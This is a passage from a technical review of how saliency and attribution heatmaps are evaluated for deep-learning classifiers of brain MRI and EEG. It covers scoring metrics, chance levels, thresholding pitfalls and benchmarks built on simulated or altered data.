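Mutual information measures how much knowing a voxel's score reduces uncertainty about its reference value. In map B, the scores identify the signal voxels exactly, so they remove all 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A reversed map, with 1 for the signal voxels and 2 for the rest, would also get 0.72, so mutual information can't detect that a map is reversed. It also depends on how the researcher bins the scores. If every voxel had a unique score and its own bin, every map would reach the maximum. Its advantage is that the map and the reference can be in different units. *Comparing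 interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022) uses it to compare heatmaps with ordinary fMRI activity maps.

Siegel and colleagues also test whether a heatmap picks out the right anatomical structure. They score each region of a brain atlas by the 99th percentile of the heat inside it. The true positive rate is the share of cases in which the true region ranks among the top three. They allow three regions because small folds next to the target sometimes rank very high and may help the model find the target's boundary. The atlas has 191 regions, or 101 if matching left and right structures count as one, so random guessing would succeed only 2–3% of the time.

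A map could have a perfect true positive rate and still spread heat over the rest of the brain, so the team also measures a false positive rate. This is the share of cases where heat more than 2 cm from the region exceeds the 99th percentile of the heat in and around the region. The usual false positive rate is instead the share of empty voxels that a map highlights. If the team's definition is taken literally, one stray hot voxel 3 cm away counts against a map, but no amount of heat 1 cm away does.

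### Small regions and AUROC

AUROC can be misleadingly high when the signal occupies a tiny part of the image. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) added two artificial lesions, each 10 pixels wide, to images of 140 × 192 pixels. Almost every attribution method got a relatively high AUROC, including some whose maps mostly reproduced the background.

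A map can have a high AUROC even when its brightest pixels all miss the lesions, because the lesions contain only about 160 of the 26,880 pixels. For example, a map could rank 1,000 empty pixels first, then all the lesion pixels, then everything else. Its brightest spots would all be errors, but each lesion pixel would still rank above 96% of the empty ones, so the AUROC would be 0.96.

Budding and colleagues prefer two stricter measures. Average precision is computed by ranking pixels from highest to lowest score, finding at each lesion pixel the share of pixels so far that belong to a lesion, and averaging those shares. It is about 0.07 for the imaginary map. For precision at 99% specificity, the cutoff is set so that at most 1% of empty pixels score above it. The measure is the share of pixels above the cutoff that belong to a lesion, which would be zero for this map.

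### What a useless map would score

The uniform map in the ten-voxel brain has an RMA of 0.20 because the region contains a fifth of the voxels. In general, the chance level for RMA is the region's share of the image. An RMA of 0.20 is therefore no better than chance here, but it would be 20 times chance for a structure that fills 1% of the brain.

In the simulated EEG of Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, a uniform map's RMA differs greatly between the two tests. Each recording lasts one second. In the timing test, the signal is a brief response 50 or 100 ms wide, so a uniform map scores about 0.05 to 0.10. In the frequency test, it is a burst of rhythmic activity lasting 400 to 600 ms, so a uniform map scores roughly 0.5. Their summary highlights every method that averages above 0.55 in either test, a threshold far above the uniform map's score for the brief responses but barely above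 it for the bursts.

Chance levels also complicate comparisons between targets. When Arras and colleagues kept only questions about large objects, the gradient method's average RMA rose from 0.49 to 0.82. They plausibly attribute such increases to easier questions, but a uniform map's score would also have risen.

Even a uniform map may be too easy to beat, since heatmaps can highlight structure in real images regardless of the classifier. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, hid shapes made of four blocks in noisy images and compared 16 attribution methods with four maps that ignore the classifier: random noise, the image itself and two edge-detection filters. When the shapes could move and rotate against a smooth background, one of the edge filters outperformed nearly every attribution method. Clark and colleagues caution that the shapes were unusually conspicuous in this task.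 But ventricles are also conspicuous in brain scans, so a heatmap's good score on a ventricle target means little unless the heatmap outscores an edge filter.

### Signs, squares and smoothing

RMA doesn't work with the negative scores that many attribution methods produce. If a map has scores of 5 inside the region and 1 and −4 outside it, the total is 2 and the RMA is 2.5. Researchers must either take absolute values or discard the negative scores. Siegel and colleagues took absolute values for brain scans because they wanted to know which areas affected the prediction in either direction. For photographs they kept only the positive scores, which support the correct label.

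Taking absolute values merges positive and negative contributions into one map, and a single score for that map can't show whether a method explains one kind better than the other. In *BEAM*, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) built image classifiers by hand so that they knew each pixel's exact contribution. They found that attribution methods did not explain positive and negative contributions equally well.

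Squaring the scores also removes the signs, but it favours maps with a few extreme values. It raises map A's RMA from 0.50 to 0.83 and map B's from 0.33 to 0.50, although the voxel ranks and both AUROCs stay the same. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the scores for a pixel's red, green and blue values, and sums of squares generally gave the highest RMA. Their RMAs therefore can't be compared with ones computed from absolute values.

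Smoothing spreads each voxel's score over its neighbours, which raises the RMA of a map that narrowly misses the region. If the ten voxels are in a row and all the heat is on voxel 3, just outside the region, the RMA is 0. Replacing each voxel's score with the average of itself and its two neighbours moves a third of the heat into voxel 2 and raises the RMA to 0.33. But if all the heat was on voxel 2, the same smoothing lowers the RMA from 1.00 to 0.67.

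Siegel and colleagues smoothed their maps by 4 mm for this reason. They took absolute values before smoothing. In the reverse order, neighbouring scores of 3 and −3 would cancel out, and both voxels would look unimportant. They also widened the anatomical regions by 2 mm because a structure's boundary helps to determine its volume. Widening a region also raises the chance level. In the row of ten voxels, adding voxel 3 raises it from 0.20 to 0.30.

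Clark and colleagues account for near misses without blurring the map. They scale the heatmap and the true region to the same total, then compute the earth mover's distance, which is the least total distance the heat would have to move to match the region. They divide this by the greatest distance between any two pixels and subtract the result from 1. For the row of ten voxels, a map with all its heat on voxel 3 scores 0.83 and one with all its heat on voxel 10 scores 0.06, although both have an RMA of zero. A uniform map scores 0.56, so this score also has to be compared with its chance level.

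### Choosing the threshold after seeing the answer

A threshold sets low scores to zero. Removing every score below 2 gives maps A and B a perfect RMA, which hides the haze that made up half or more of each map. The equal scores also hide the difference between the maps, since map A still misses a signal voxel.

Choosing the cutoff after comparing the map with the reference is especially risky. For example, random rankings of the ten voxels contain no information. If the researcher always highlights the top two voxels, the average Dice overlap is 0.20, and no other fixed number gives an average above 0.33. But if they try every cutoff on each map and keep the best result, the average rises to 0.50. This happens because a random ranking sometimes puts a signal voxel first and sometimes has both in the top five, and the researcher can pick whichever cutoff gives that ranking its highest score.

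Siegel and colleagues compared five cutoffs and kept the top 1% of scores in each brain map because this gave the highest results in nearly all cases. Choosing a cutoff this way is much less of a problem than choosing one for each map, since a single cutoff had to suit thousands of people and every method. They also found that using the best cutoff for each combination of task and method changed the results very little and left the rankings much the same. Choosing the cutoff on some of the people and reporting results for the rest would still have been safer. Because they removed 99% of the scores, their RMA describes only the brightest parts of a map.

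The attribution method's settings can inflate a score in the same way. Arras and colleagues state that they chose each method's best settings using the true regions. Integrated Gradients had an average RMA of 0.71 with the best of three baselines but only 0.27 with an all-zero image. SmoothGrad's score would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its developers recommend. Arras and colleagues then applied the chosen settings to harder questions about the same pictures, which is a fairer test. But someone explaining a dementia classifier has no true region to tune against, so 0.71 is closer to a best case than to what they should expect.

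### Averaging maps or averaging scores

Suppose eight people have the same two signal voxels. Each person's map has a 2 at both signal voxels, a stray 4 at one empty voxel and zero everywhere else. The stray voxel is different for each person. Every map has an RMA of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.88. Averaging the maps reduces each stray 4 to 0.5, which raises the AUROC to 1.00. The RMA stays at 0.50 because averaging spreads the misplaced heat over more voxels without removing any of it. A threshold applied after averaging would remove that heat and raise the RMA to 1.00.

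A good averaged map doesn't show that a doctor can trust the map for one patient. Siegel and colleagues score each person's map, then average the scores. They use averaged maps only for display. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* reports results for both individual and group maps. Lesions are in different places in different people, so only individual scoring makes sense for them.

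Scores for individual maps can also differ widely from the average. In the coloured-shapes test, the gradient method's RMA averaged 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so many maps scored much higher or lower.

### Why EEG electrodes need a different reference

Every region-based score assumes that a place is either inside the region or outside it. For EEG this works in time, because a response begins and ends at the same moments on every electrode. It doesn't work across the scalp, because one source reaches several electrodes with different strengths. In the head model described earlier, the source under C4 reaches C3, C4 and F4 with strengths of 1.51, 19.70 and 7.84. If the researcher counts every electrode that receives some signal, all three are inside the region and every possible map has an RMA of 1, including one that highlights only C3. If they count only C4, a map that exactly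 reproduces the three strengths has an RMA of 0.68.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal therefore use cosine similarity for the scalp. They project the simulated source through the head model to calculate how strongly it appears at each electrode, divide by the largest value, and compare the heatmap with the result. (The formula in their paper omits the squares under the square roots, presumably a misprint.) In the three-electrode case, the map that reproduces the strengths gets 1.00, a map of C4 alone gets 0.93 and a map of C3 alone gets 0.07. But a uniform map gets 0.79, because the reference has no negative values and a uniform map partly resembles any such pattern. A uniform map would score differently on their 62 electrodes, and readers need that score to judge whether a cosine of 0.8 is good.

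The projected reference is also an activation pattern, so a heatmap that faithfully shows a suppressor electrode will score lower. Neither cosine similarity nor RMA can distinguish this drop from one caused by an error in the attribution method.

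## Planting signals in simulated data

Every score in the previous section requires a region that contains the signal. An experimenter who simulates the recordings can choose that region by deciding when the signal starts, how fast it oscillates and where in the brain it comes from. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal tested twelve attribution methods this way in 2023. Researchers now apply much larger models to EEG, but the design of the test has changed little.

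### Building an artificial EEG recording

They used SEREEGA, a toolbox that calculates what scalp electrodes would record from chosen sources in the brain. It uses the equation x = Ms introduced earlier, with M taken from the New York head model, a detailed reconstruction of the head's tissues with about 75,000 possible source locations. Each recording lasted one second, with 62 electrodes and 250 samples per electrode.

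To make a recording, the team picked a source location and pointed the source's current straight at the scalp, which keeps its scalp map compact, then gave this source the planted signal. They scattered about 60 other sources at random over the brain and gave each one pink noise, which, like real EEG, is strongest at low frequencies. After projecting all the sources onto the electrodes, they added independent noise to each electrode to imitate sensor error.

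They did this at five signal-to-noise ratios, from −3.5 to −23 decibels (dB). The noise has about twice the power of the signal at −3.5 dB and about 200 times at −23 dB.

The team set three tasks. In the timing task, each recording contained one brief deflection of 1 to 13 µV, modelled on the brain's response when a person is knocked off balance. Each of the four classes had 10,000 recordings.

| Class | Direction | Centre | Width | Source |
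|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 60 ms | 50 ms | One of five locations near the midline |
| 2 | Positive | 900 ms | 100 ms | Same five locations |
| 3 | Negative | 500 ms | 100 ms | Same five locations |
| 4 | Negative | 500 ms | 100 ms | Five other locations, about 3 cm further back |

In the frequency task, every recording contains a burst of rhythmic activity, and the four classes differ only in the burst's frequency band: 3–8, 8–13, 14–30 or 30–58 Hz. In the scalp task, both classes contain the same deflections and bursts, but the sources are in the left hemisphere for one class and the right hemisphere for the other.

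The classifier was a deliberately ordinary convolutional network. Five layers filtered each electrode's signal separately over time, another layer combined the electrodes, and the final layers assigned the class. Its accuracy on recordings outside the training data fell as the noise grew.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Scalp task | Timing task | Frequency task |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 dB | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
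| −12 dB | 94.3% | 95.4% | 84.5% |
| −16 dB | 87.8% | 90.2% | 70.1% |
| −19 dB | 82.1% | 84.9% | 57.1% |
| −23 dB | 71.7% | 73.7% | 42.0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% |

At the lowest ratio, the network often fails to find the planted signal. A heatmap that misses the signal may then accurately reflect a poor classifier, so results from networks with high accuracy are a better test of the attribution methods.

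### How the twelve methods did

Six of the methods are the gradient, guided backpropagation, input times gradient, DeepLift, LRP and GradCAM, all described earlier. Deconvolution runs the network in reverse. FullGrad adds the gradients of the network's internal constants to the input gradient. The other four are variants of GradCAM. GradCAM++ weights the feature maps with a more complex formula, and ScoreCAM weights them by masking the input and measuring how the output changes. LayerCAM uses all the layers instead of only the last, and Guided GradCAM multiplies GradCAM's map by the guided backpropagation map.

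Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal scored the timing and frequency tasks by RMA and the scalp task by cosine similarity.

| Task | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | DeepLift, then LRP and input times gradient | GradCAM++, then GradCAM and ScoreCAM |
| Frequency | DeepLift, then LRP and input times gradient | ScoreCAM and GradCAM++, then GradCAM and LayerCAM |
| Scalp | GradCAM and ScoreCAM | Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and Guided GradCAM |

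DeepLift, LRP and input times gradient also scored fairly high on the scalp task, and their maps changed as they should when the team scrambled the network or the labels. The paper therefore recommends DeepLift or LRP for general use. LRP and input times gradient are nearly the same calculation in a network like this one, so their agreement is not independent support.

In the frequency task, the ground truth is the stretch of time that contains the burst, so a map can get a perfect score without showing which frequency the network used.

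GradCAM's timing is poor because it builds its map from the network's late layers. The network merges neighbouring time samples in pairs after four of its layers, so the late layers have one value for every 16 samples, or 64 ms. Stretching the map back to 250 samples can't restore the lost detail, and the response in class 1 is only 50 ms wide. Each late value also depends on about 140 input samples, more than half the recording.

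Pooling merges time samples but not electrodes, so GradCAM kept full detail across the scalp. Many other EEG networks combine electrodes in their first layers, and Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal warn that GradCAM can't score electrodes in those networks. GradCAM's scalp maps also got worse faster than those of other methods at the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

The high cosines of GradCAM and ScoreCAM may be partly due to the measure. Both methods produce smooth maps without negative values, and even a uniform map can score well. ScoreCAM's scalp maps hardly changed when the team scrambled the network, so a high cosine does not show that a map reflects what the network learned.

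### Patterns that only a non-linear model can find

*XAI-TRIS*, the image benchmark of Clark and colleagues, makes the classification itself harder. Each of its 64 × 64 images contains one or both of two shapes, a T and an L. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. The image is α × shape + (1 − α) × noise, where α sets the strength of the signal.
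- The multiplicative task has the same layout, but the shape changes the strength of the noise behind it and leaves the average brightness alone.
- In the moving task, the shape can be anywhere in the image and can be rotated.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes. In one class they are both brighter or both darker than the background, and in the other class one is brighter and one is darker.

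The XOR task resembles the earlier example of two brain regions that are informative only together, so the ground truth would be empty under Wilming and colleagues' association requirement. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes as important because they built the classes from them. That seems right, but they also describe their ground truth as equivalent to the association requirement.

For each task, they generated 40,000 images with each of three backgrounds: independent noise, smooth noise and photographs. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and, where one could work, a linear model. They adjusted α until average accuracy reached at least 80%, and computed maps only for images that all the suitable classifiers got right.

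No attribution method was best throughout, and many were no better than maps that ignore the classifier. An edge filter beat nearly all of them on the moving task and on the XOR task with a smooth background. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which had scored almost perfectly in the earlier linear benchmark, did well when the shapes stayed in place but worse when they moved. Networks with almost equal accuracy could have very different maps. In the moving task with a smooth background, both networks classified at least 99.5% of images correctly, yet the methods explained the convolutional one much better.

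Most scores were lower with smooth noise than with independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors. In smooth noise, neighboring pixels are correlated, so a classifier can use a pixel beside the shape to estimate and subtract the noise behind the shape. Volume conduction creates similar correlations in EEG. But the smooth-noise tests also used a weaker signal in three of the four tasks, so suppressors may not account for the whole drop.

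### When a missing response is the evidence

An accurate classifier may identify a recording's class from the absence of a signal that another class would have. In the timing task, a network could identify class 1 from the lack of a response at either 500 or 900 ms, without using the data at 60 ms. This would violate the usual assumption of a planted-signal test, that an accurate classifier uses the signal planted in the recording.

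A simpler version has two classes. Class 1 has a response of 10 µV in an early window and nothing in a late window, so x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0. Class 2 has the reverse. Three linear models separate the classes perfectly, each outputting 5 for class 1 and −5 for class 2. The table shows the size of the scores for a class 1 recording, with the early window first.

| Model | Gradient | Input times gradient | DeepLift, average recording as baseline |
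|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − 5 | 1, 0 | 10, 0 | 5, 0 |
| 5 − x₂ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |
| (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The second model uses only the late window. The gradient map correctly places all its relevance there, but its RMA is zero because the planted response is in the early window. Input times gradient gives a blank map because the input in the late window is zero. DeepLift also gives a blank map with a baseline of zero, but with an average recording as the baseline, it assigns relevance to the late window because that window is quieter than average.

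Training may favour the third model because, if both windows contain equally strong, independent noise, averaging the two pieces of evidence halves the noise variance in the output. In that case, the best of the three classifiers takes half its evidence from a missing response, and an accurate gradient map for it has an RMA of only 0.5.

This may have affected the 2023 ranking. The three methods that led the timing task, DeepLift, LRP and input times gradient, all gave little credit to quiet windows, in DeepLift's case because the team used zeros as its baseline. This advantage would shrink as noise fills the quiet windows. It also can't have been overwhelming, because the gradient method located the responses fairly well without it.

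Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show that trained networks use the absence of features. They trained a small network to distinguish images with a green pixel from images without one. For the class without green, Integrated Gradients highlighted pixels of other colours and did not show that green mattered. In VGG19, a standard network for photographs, they took the images that most strongly activated each late unit and pasted in a patch that activated the unit least. Average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94, but only to 2.68 with a random patch.

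They address this by computing the score for one class on examples of another. In the two-window case, applying input times gradient to the second model's class 1 output on a class 2 recording gives the late window a score of −10, which shows that a late response counts against class 1. This approach requires many more maps, and a noisy attribution method can produce negative scores for other reasons.

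Clark and colleagues changed the ground truth instead. In their linear and multiplicative tasks, both shapes' positions count as correct in every image, because a missing T is as informative as a present L. With this rule, the gradient maps of all three models above get an RMA of 1. But in the EEG timing task, about 250 ms of each second would count as correct under this rule, up from 50 or 100 ms, so a uniform map would score about 0.25.

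### Clues outside the planted window

Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating time series with planted features, points out that high accuracy doesn't show that the classifier used the planted feature if something else in the data also separates the classes. The generating process may introduce such a difference by accident.

Standardising each series separately can spread class information beyond the planted signal. Suppose a 60-sample wave sits in 150 samples of noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the wave's amplitude is 1 in one class and 2 in the other. Dividing each series by its own standard deviation shrinks the noise more when the wave is stronger. Outside the wave, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.91 in the first class and 0.75 in the second. A network could usually identify the class from this background alone, and a heatmap that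 accurately highlighted the background would look wrong.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, planted features of this kind at random positions in eight datasets. The classes differed only in the feature's amplitude or length. In seven datasets, the maps matched the planted window better for the class with the stronger or longer feature. Baer and colleagues conclude that the attribution methods themselves perform differently across classes. The networks may instead have detected the strong feature and assigned the other class when it was absent. Because the feature could be anywhere, evidence of its absence would come from the whole series, and a map of that evidence would extend beyond the weak feature's window.

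### Making the recordings more realistic

Simulated pink noise lacks the artifacts that blinks, muscle activity and loose electrodes produce in real EEG. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal accept this limitation because simulation lets them know which signal an explanation should find. The omission matters because, according to reviews they cite, 60–70% of deep-learning studies of EEG do nothing about artifacts, which means that many classifiers trained on real recordings receive them as input.

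Artifacts could also change the ranking of the methods. Suppose a blink reaches 100 µV where the network's gradient is 0.1, and a brain response reaches 5 µV where the gradient is 1. The gradient method ranks the response first, but input times gradient ranks the blink first, with a score of 10 against 5 for the response. A simulation without large artifacts would not show this difference.

The most recent test of the 2023 kind covers newer models but not this problem. Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, simulated 400 recordings in four classes, each with a rhythm in a different frequency band from a randomly placed source. They tested two networks trained from scratch and three large pretrained models: LaBraM, CBraMod and LUNA. To find out which frequencies and sources mattered, they converted each ordinary heatmap with the formula

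Aᵢ = zᵢ Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ (rⱼ / xⱼ)

Here rⱼ is the score of input xⱼ, zᵢ is the strength of frequency or source i, and W is the matrix that rebuilds the recording from those strengths. For input times gradient, rⱼ/xⱼ is the slope, so the formula is the chain rule from calculus.

The band with the most positive heat was the correct one in 94–100% of recordings, depending on the model and method. The explanations placed the signal in the correct brain region, out of five, 60–69% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the average location error was about 3 cm. Integrated Gradients gave the most accurate locations. Shama and colleagues could not find a stable version of LRP for the three pretrained models, so half of the 2023 recommendation is hard to follow for current EEG models.

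These scores are less impressive than they look. The simulation adds no background activity or sensor noise, and the models classified at least 99.5% of recordings correctly. The formula also multiplies by zᵢ, which is large only where the recording contains activity. With one rhythm from one source, a frequency spectrum would probably identify the band without any classifier, much as an edge filter finds a T in smooth noise. For location, the equivalent baseline would be a source estimate made without the classifier.

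*Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic signal source, the Jansen-Rit model, which is a set of equations for interacting populations of neurons. A network estimates four properties of those populations from seven summary features of the EEG. It also learns a weight, or gate, for each feature, which researchers sometimes read as the feature's importance. No window contains a planted answer to check the gates against, so the team measured importance by retraining the network without each feature in turn. Total signal power mattered most by far, but the gates ranked it last or second to last. Across the seven features, the two rankings had correlations of about −0.6. The study tests estimation rather than classification, and even its noisiest recordings, at 5 dB, were much cleaner than the easiest ones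 from 2023.

Researchers testing other EEG and MEG methods have already built some of what a heatmap benchmark needs. MEG (magnetoencephalography) records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. *Joint estimation of source dynamics and interactions from MEG data* (2025) starts from recordings made on the surface of a patient's brain and projects them to simulated MEG sensors. It uses a finer head model to generate the data than to analyse them, so the analysis relies on an imperfect model, as it would in practice. *iCanClean Removes Motion, Muscle, Eye, and Line-Noise Artifacts from Phantom EEG* (2023) describes an artificial head that broadcasts known brain-like signals together with muscle and eye activity taken from human recordings. A heatmap benchmark could combine a planted response with either kind of data.

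The simulated data could also include recordings with no planted signal. *ICA-S3M* (2026) reports such a check on a convolutional network that removes artifacts from EEG. The simulated brain activity contained no alpha rhythm, but the network's output had a clear alpha peak, even on an electrode without artifacts. A heatmap that highlighted a missing rhythm would be harder to judge, because the classifier might be using the rhythm's absence.

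## Real brain scans with a known source of signal

Simulated recordings leave out much of what makes real brain data hard to classify. With structural MRI, researchers can keep the real anatomy and still know where the signal is. They can either add an artificial lesion to a real scan or train the network on unaltered scans to predict a quantity that depends on only one part of the brain.

### Adding artificial lesions

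In their 2021 study, Budding and colleagues put two small round lesions in each image of one class and none in the other. They added the same lesions to slices from real MRI scans and to smooth computer-generated noise cut to the shape of a brain, so that only the background differed. Their networks classified about 94% of the MRI images and 98% of the noise images correctly.

The attribution methods performed differently when the background changed. The gradient method and the plainest version of LRP gave clearer maps on the real slices than on artificial noise, while PatternNet scored better on the noise. Guided backpropagation and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background. A ranking of methods based on artificial noise may therefore not hold for brain scans, even when the planted signal is identical.

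Some methods, including the gradient, also showed lesion-like spots in images without lesions. This may not be an error, because the absence of lesions is the evidence for the no-lesion class, just as missing responses were evidence in the simulated EEG. Budding and colleagues scored only the images with lesions.

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, avoided this problem by putting lesions in both classes. They added three to five lesions to each slice, using scans from 1,007 healthy young adults. The lesions resembled white matter hyperintensities, which are bright spots that become common with age. One class had round lesions and the other had irregular ones, according to the measure

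compactness = 4πA / p²

where A is a lesion's area and p its perimeter. A circle scores 1, and a strip six times as long as it is wide scores 0.38. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

The team started with networks pretrained either to classify photographs or to tell women's brain scans from men's, then retrained varying numbers of layers on the lesions. They scored each heatmap by taking its hottest pixels, as many as there were lesion pixels in the image, and calculating the share that fell inside a lesion.

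The networks first trained on photographs classified the lesions more accurately but often produced worse heatmaps, especially when most of their layers kept the weights from that training. When Oliveira and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans produced better heatmaps with every attribution method. Heatmap scores also varied widely between images, ranging from very poor to very good among 2,371 images that all the networks classified correctly.

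A map can also score lower in this test for correctly showing that the network uses tissue outside the lesions. The team multiplied the lesions by the underlying scan, so a lesion's brightness depends on the tissue beneath it. Nearby tissue can then act as a suppressor, like the pixels beside the shapes in *XAI-TRIS*.

Arudkar, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers*, simulated a disease more subtly, by smoothly warping real scans at fixed places. The warping either shrank white matter in the cerebellum or deformed the right ventricle. Each simulated patient's scan had one of these changes, chosen at random, because real diseases also differ between patients. Warping looks more like atrophy than a pasted lesion does, but it also blurs the image slightly, and a network could learn to detect the blur instead of the change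 in shape.

### Conspicuous lesions

Siegel and colleagues object to all such alterations because the network may learn to detect artificial patterns, and an attribution method that explains this well may do worse on natural anatomy. A lesion that is brighter than its surroundings is also a problem because it is both informative and conspicuous, so a good score doesn't show which of these properties led the method to highlight it.

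Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Feature salience* using photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some networks on pictures with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made the watermark a useful clue. They trained other networks with the watermark on half of each, so that it carried no information. The first group did use the watermark, since their AUROC for telling cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it was no longer informative.

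The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. With all five attribution methods, the watermarked area received about twice the image's average heat when the watermark was visible, and about the average when it wasn't. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained only 2–3% of the variation in these scores. An edge filter gave similar results.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mainly on conspicuousness and little on what the network learned. This may go slightly too far, because networks trained without any watermarks became somewhat less accurate when watermarks appeared. The watermarks therefore affected their outputs, and a faithful map should show that. The study also didn't include SmoothGrad or GradCAM. Still, its findings are a good reason to distrust high scores on bright lesions.

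### Changing the target instead of the scan

Siegel and colleagues left about 45,000 UK Biobank scans unaltered and changed what the network had to predict. They began with standard measurements of single regions, such as the volume of the left hippocampus. A network can estimate these from other regions, as in the earlier ventricle example, so they removed from each measurement whatever was predictable from those regions.

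For the hippocampus, they took 99 measurements of structures below the cortex and discarded every one that concerned the hippocampus on either side. They then applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a list of uncorrelated components, ordered by how much of the total variation each one captures. The leading components reflect influences such as head size and ageing. Finally, they fitted the regional measurement v to the first K components:

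v = β₀ + β₁p₁ + … + βₖpₖ + r

The residual r is the constructed target. If a person's hippocampus has a volume of 4.2 cm³ and the components predict 4.0 cm³, the network has to predict 0.2 cm³. For cortical regions, the components came from 444 cortical measurements.

The team chose K by eye, removing more components until a map of the voxels correlated with the residual shrank to the intended region. The table shows the results for all ten targets. Its last column is the share of significantly correlated voxels that lay within the target region after the correction.

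| Target | Components removed | R², raw measure | R², corrected | R², region removed | Correlated voxels in region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum intensity | 75 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Putamen intensity | 20 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Hippocampus volume | 45 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Caudate volume | 25 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Lateral ventricle volume | 55 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 97% |
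| Brain stem volume | 15 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 45% |
| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 100 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 60% |
| Short insular gyrus thickness | 325 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 52% |
| Gyrus rectus area | 425 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Orbital gyrus area | 145 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 96% |

R² is the share of variation that a network predicts, so 0 means it does no better than guessing the average. The "region removed" column shows the masking check. The team set every voxel in the target region to zero, trained a new network on the remaining brain and tested it on scans with the same gap. For nine of the ten targets, the new network predicted almost none of the variation. For the brain stem, R² was 0.31, which Siegel and colleagues attribute to its extensive connections and its large, distinct shape. Heat outside the brain stem could therefore be correct for that target.

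How much the check proves also depends on how much tissue the team removed. Before deleting the region, they widened it by 20 mm according to the methods section, but by 2 mm according to the appendix. For a spherical structure with a 10 mm radius, widening by 2 mm makes the deleted volume 1.7 times as large as the structure, and widening by 20 mm makes it 27 times as large. The 20 mm figure seems more likely, because elsewhere they cite the check as evidence that there is no information more than 2 cm from the target. If so, the check cannot show whether heat 1 cm away is wrong.

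### How the methods did on single regions

SmoothGrad did well, but GradCAM and LRP, which Siegel and colleagues found to be the most common methods in surveys of brain imaging, did badly. The table gives the true positive rate, which is how often the target ranked among the three hottest regions, and the false positive rate, which is how often a map had a strong hotspot more than 2 cm away from the target. The LRP column covers four standard sets of rules.

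| Target | True positives, GradCAM | True positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum intensity | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen intensity | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Hippocampus volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Caudate volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
| Short insular gyrus thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
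| Gyrus rectus area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |
| Orbital gyrus area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |

GradCAM's results were erratic, although Siegel and colleagues say that it consistently failed. It found the caudate in 84% of cases but never found the nearby putamen. Taking the map from an earlier, finer layer raised its success on the hippocampus from 6% to 65% but lowered it on the caudate from 84% to 8%. No layer worked for all the targets, and someone explaining a real diagnosis would not know which layer to choose.

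LRP's maps often showed hotspots on both sides of the brain, although each of these targets was on only one side. A reader could easily mistake this pattern for a distributed effect of disease. LRP did comparatively well on the ventricles and brain stem, which have sharp, high-contrast borders.

SmoothGrad also had a significantly higher average RMA than every version of LRP and GradCAM (p < 0.00001), but with thousands of people in the test set, even a small difference would be significant. The main figures don't show the size of the difference, because they rescale the scores so that the worst method on each task gets 0 and the best gets 1. SmoothGrad could have ranked first whether its maps put a third of their heat in the target or nearly all of it.

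Input times gradient and DeepLift were also reliable. These two and SmoothGrad are the methods that assigned less heat to the ventricles in patients with multiple sclerosis, so the benchmark supports their result in the earlier disagreement. It doesn't settle the disagreement, because predicting age is a different task from measuring one region.

### Is heat outside the region always wrong?

The masking check does not support Siegel and colleagues' description of any heat outside the target region as "verifiably spurious", because the correction itself can turn the rest of the brain into a suppressor.

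Suppose a region's volume is v = g + r, where g is the part that other regions predict and r is the residual. The network has to predict r. The target region shows v and the other regions show g, so the best network computes v − g. This has the same form as the earlier two-channel example, where subtracting an empty channel cancelled the heartbeat. If g and r vary equally, the results are:

| Part of the scan available | Best possible R² |
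|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1 |
| Everything except the target region | 0 |
| Target region only | 0.5 |

Removing the target region brings R² to zero because the residual is, by construction, uncorrelated with g. But the best network depends equally on the target and on the rest of the brain, so an accurate gradient map of it would have an RMA of only 0.5. The masking check shows that the other regions can't replace the target, but it doesn't rule out that the network uses them.

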